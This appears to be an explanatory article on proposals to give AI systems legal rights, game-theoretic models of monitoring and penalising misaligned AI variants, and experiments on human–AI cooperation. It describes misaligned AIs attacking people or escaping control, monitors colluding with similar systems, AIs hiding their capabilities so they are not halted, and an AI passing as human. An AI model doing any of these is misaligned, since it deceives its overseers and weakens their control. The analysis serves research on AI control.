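They also argue that an AI system would have to be extremely powerful to ignore the damage from a war. It would need to win with almost no risk and prevent humans on the verge of defeat from destroying what it wanted. Even an off-switch that might fail would add to the AI's expected losses from attacking. So would an emergency system for crippling the production of advanced AI chips, which would probably hurt the AI more than it hurt people. These measures work even if trade is worthless, but peace then depends on deterrence, which lasts only while the damage remains large compared with what the AI could gain.

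### If trade makes the AI stronger

An AI system could use its earnings to buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein say the danger is greatest with moderately powerful systems. A weak system could not do much harm even with money, and one that could already defeat humanity easily would be just as dangerous without rights. A system in between might trade peacefully until it was strong enough to attack. But they argue that conflict with such a system is almost certain without rights, so at worst rights only delay it.

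A delay can still do harm. In the example of the AI system whose chance of winning was about to rise from 0.4 to 0.8, the town expected 230 from fighting now and at most 170 from peace. If the AI system financed that rise by selling to the town, the town would have to gain at least 60 from the trade to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein recognise that humans could lose a later war that they might have won if they had fought sooner.

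Salib and Goldstein's main remedy is to attach duties to the rights. AI systems would not be allowed to improve their own abilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence. They might also have to record what they use their computing power for and give regulators copies of the models they run on. Once a system had property and trading rights to lose, courts could match penalties to the seriousness of the violation. Salib and Goldstein would base penalties on how much a violation helped the system escape control, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet.

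These duties could slow the growth of the AI system's power, but they would not ensure that the town kept its baseline. If the power stations' owners sold all their electricity to the AI system, a court would enforce the contract even if tenants could no longer heat their homes. Salib and Goldstein judge rights by whether they prevent a catastrophic conflict, but people could still be dispossessed without one. The town would therefore need further rules, such as a reserved supply for households.

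### Who would enforce the law

Contracts protect the peace only if courts function, which requires that nobody powerful enough to destroy the courts wants to. Some scholars of international relations think law has little effect on how states treat each other, because no authority stands above them. Salib and Goldstein reply that companies, judges and police officers already live under a working legal system. A judge is unlikely to enforce an AI system's contract if the law treats the system as property, even if the judge thinks enforcement would be wise. Changing the law would change what all these people do and what they expect of one another.

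They also consider the opposite view, that useful cooperation will emerge without legal change. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson showed that neighbours often settle disputes through informal norms. But such norms work best in small communities where the same people meet repeatedly, whereas trade with AI systems would involve strangers and complicated agreements.

Salib and Goldstein accept that law cannot produce peace if the underlying incentives strongly favour war. Mohseni objects that those incentives will change once humans can neither offer AI systems enough nor do them enough damage. The law would then have the same weakness as an AI system's promise, because humans would have to trust whatever enforced it. The law could help keep the peace only while both sides still have reason to want it.

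### Penalties and selection among AI systems

So far, the AI system's goals have stayed the same. But developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, so over time one variant may displace another. Mohseni models variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave humans a share *x*, while misaligned variants leave them nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability *q* and confiscate a fraction σ of its resources.

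An aligned variant keeps 1 − *x* of its resources, and a misaligned one keeps 1 − σ*q* on average. Misaligned variants cannot spread if the expected penalty is larger than the share that aligned variants leave to humans:

σ*q* > *x*.

Suppose aligned variants leave humans 10% of their resources. Without penalties, misaligned variants would grow 11% more than aligned ones in each round. If they started as 1% of the population, they would be the majority after 44 rounds, even though no individual AI had changed its goal. If monitors detect 40% of misaligned variants and confiscate half their resources, misaligned variants lose 20% on average. Aligned variants give up only 10%, so the misaligned ones die out.

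More generous AI systems need more protection. If aligned variants left humans 30% instead of 10%, the same penalties would not stop misaligned variants from displacing the aligned ones. Monitors also have to avoid punishing the wrong systems. If aligned variants left humans 10%, misaligned variants would grow faster despite the penalties once monitors wrongly confiscated half the resources of more than about 22% of the aligned ones.

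The danger is greater if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because misaligned monitors may let others like themselves go free. Mohseni assumes that detection falls in proportion to the share of the population that is misaligned, *z*. If the monitors would detect a fraction *q*₀ of violators in an otherwise aligned population, the tipping point is

*z* = 1 − *x*/(σ*q*₀).

With the numbers from the example, this is 1 − 0.10/0.20, or 50%.

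| Misaligned share of the population | Detection rate | Expected penalty | Resources misaligned variants keep | Resources aligned variants keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0% | 40% | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| 30% | 28% | 14% | 86% | 90% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 70% | 12% | 6% | 94% | 90% |

Misaligned variants die out below the tipping point. Above it, they take over because each new one makes detection less likely. Confiscating all of a violator's resources would move the tipping point to 75%. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch, but an AI from another developer might not be independent enough if the same training flaw made both it and the AIs it watches misaligned.

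Penalties in this model include any loss a misaligned variant suffers, whether monitors fine it, customers leave it or its developer retires it. In practice, developers choose which systems to copy, and commercial success depends only partly on how many resources a system keeps. The model's conclusion therefore applies less to systems whose developers can recognise misalignment and select against it.

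Dangerous systems could become harder to recognise as they become more capable. In another part of the model, humans halt any AI that they know to be highly capable. If such AIs are not too common and hiding their abilities lowers their payoff only slightly, all of them hide, including aligned ones that value continuing. Suppose continuing is worth 100 to an AI, and an evaluation has a 30% chance of exposing the deception. The AI gains by hiding if doing so lowers its payoff by less than 70. Catching an AI hiding its abilities would not show that it was misaligned, and finding weak abilities would not show that it was safe. Mohseni therefore advises against deciding whether to halt an AI based on its capability alone.

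### Repeated games between people and AI

Whether repetition sustains cooperation also depends on how people treat a cooperative AI. In 2018, Jacob Crandall and colleagues reported that a learning algorithm could cooperate with people in repeated games about as well as people did with one another, provided the players could exchange simple messages. In 2021, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues found that people expected AI to be as cooperative as humans but were more willing to exploit it. Their participants made one-off decisions, so the AI had no chance to retaliate.

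Jiang, Wang and Hui (2025) tested repeated play with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from April 2024. Thirty people aged 18 to 29 played a prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds against each of three opponents and earned real money for their scores. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, which are Salib and Goldstein's original payoffs divided by a thousand, so the threat of permanent retaliation would again sustain cooperation only with a δ of at least 0.5. Jiang and colleagues told the participants that one opponent was a person, one was an AI following fixed rules and one was a language model, but all three were GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to maximise its own score.

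| What participants believed they were playing | Share of rounds in which they cooperated |
|---|---|
| A person | 54.0% |
| A rule-based AI | 47.5% |
| A language model | 47.7% |

Merely believing that the opponent was human raised cooperation by about 6 percentage points. Participants who believed this also took longer to decide and were more willing to accept an opponent's attempts to restore cooperation after a betrayal. Whether an AI was described as a language model or as rule-based made no difference to the overall cooperation rate, but men cooperated more with the supposed language model and women cooperated more with the supposed rule-based AI. Both differences were statistically significant, but Jiang and colleagues have no explanation for them, and each group had only 15 people.

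These results suggest that an AI might have to work a little harder than a person to earn the same cooperation. An AI could avoid this by pretending to be human, but people who discovered the deception might trust it less. The experiment used small sums, a model far less capable than today's, and participants most of whom used such models every day. No player could disable the other, so the results are more relevant to ordinary trade than to the threat of a decisive attack.

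*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) uses simulations to study how people's attitudes to losses might affect repeated games with AI. The simulated AI maximises its average payoff, while the simulated humans follow prospect theory, a psychological model in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Under typical estimates, a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. The two kinds of player behaved almost identically in some games, but in others the simulated humans departed from the standard predictions in ways one would expect from prospect theory.

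Loss aversion could make retaliation more effective against people. Suppose a person gets 5 for betraying a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 during retaliation, and has come to regard 3 as normal. Betrayal brings a gain of 2, but each round of retaliation then brings a loss of 2 that feels like 4.5. The threat of retaliation deters this person if δ is at least 0.31, compared with 0.5 for a player who weighs gains and losses equally. But people can get used to conflict. If the person came to regard 1 as normal, further retaliation would no longer feel like a loss, and a return to cooperation would feel like a gain.
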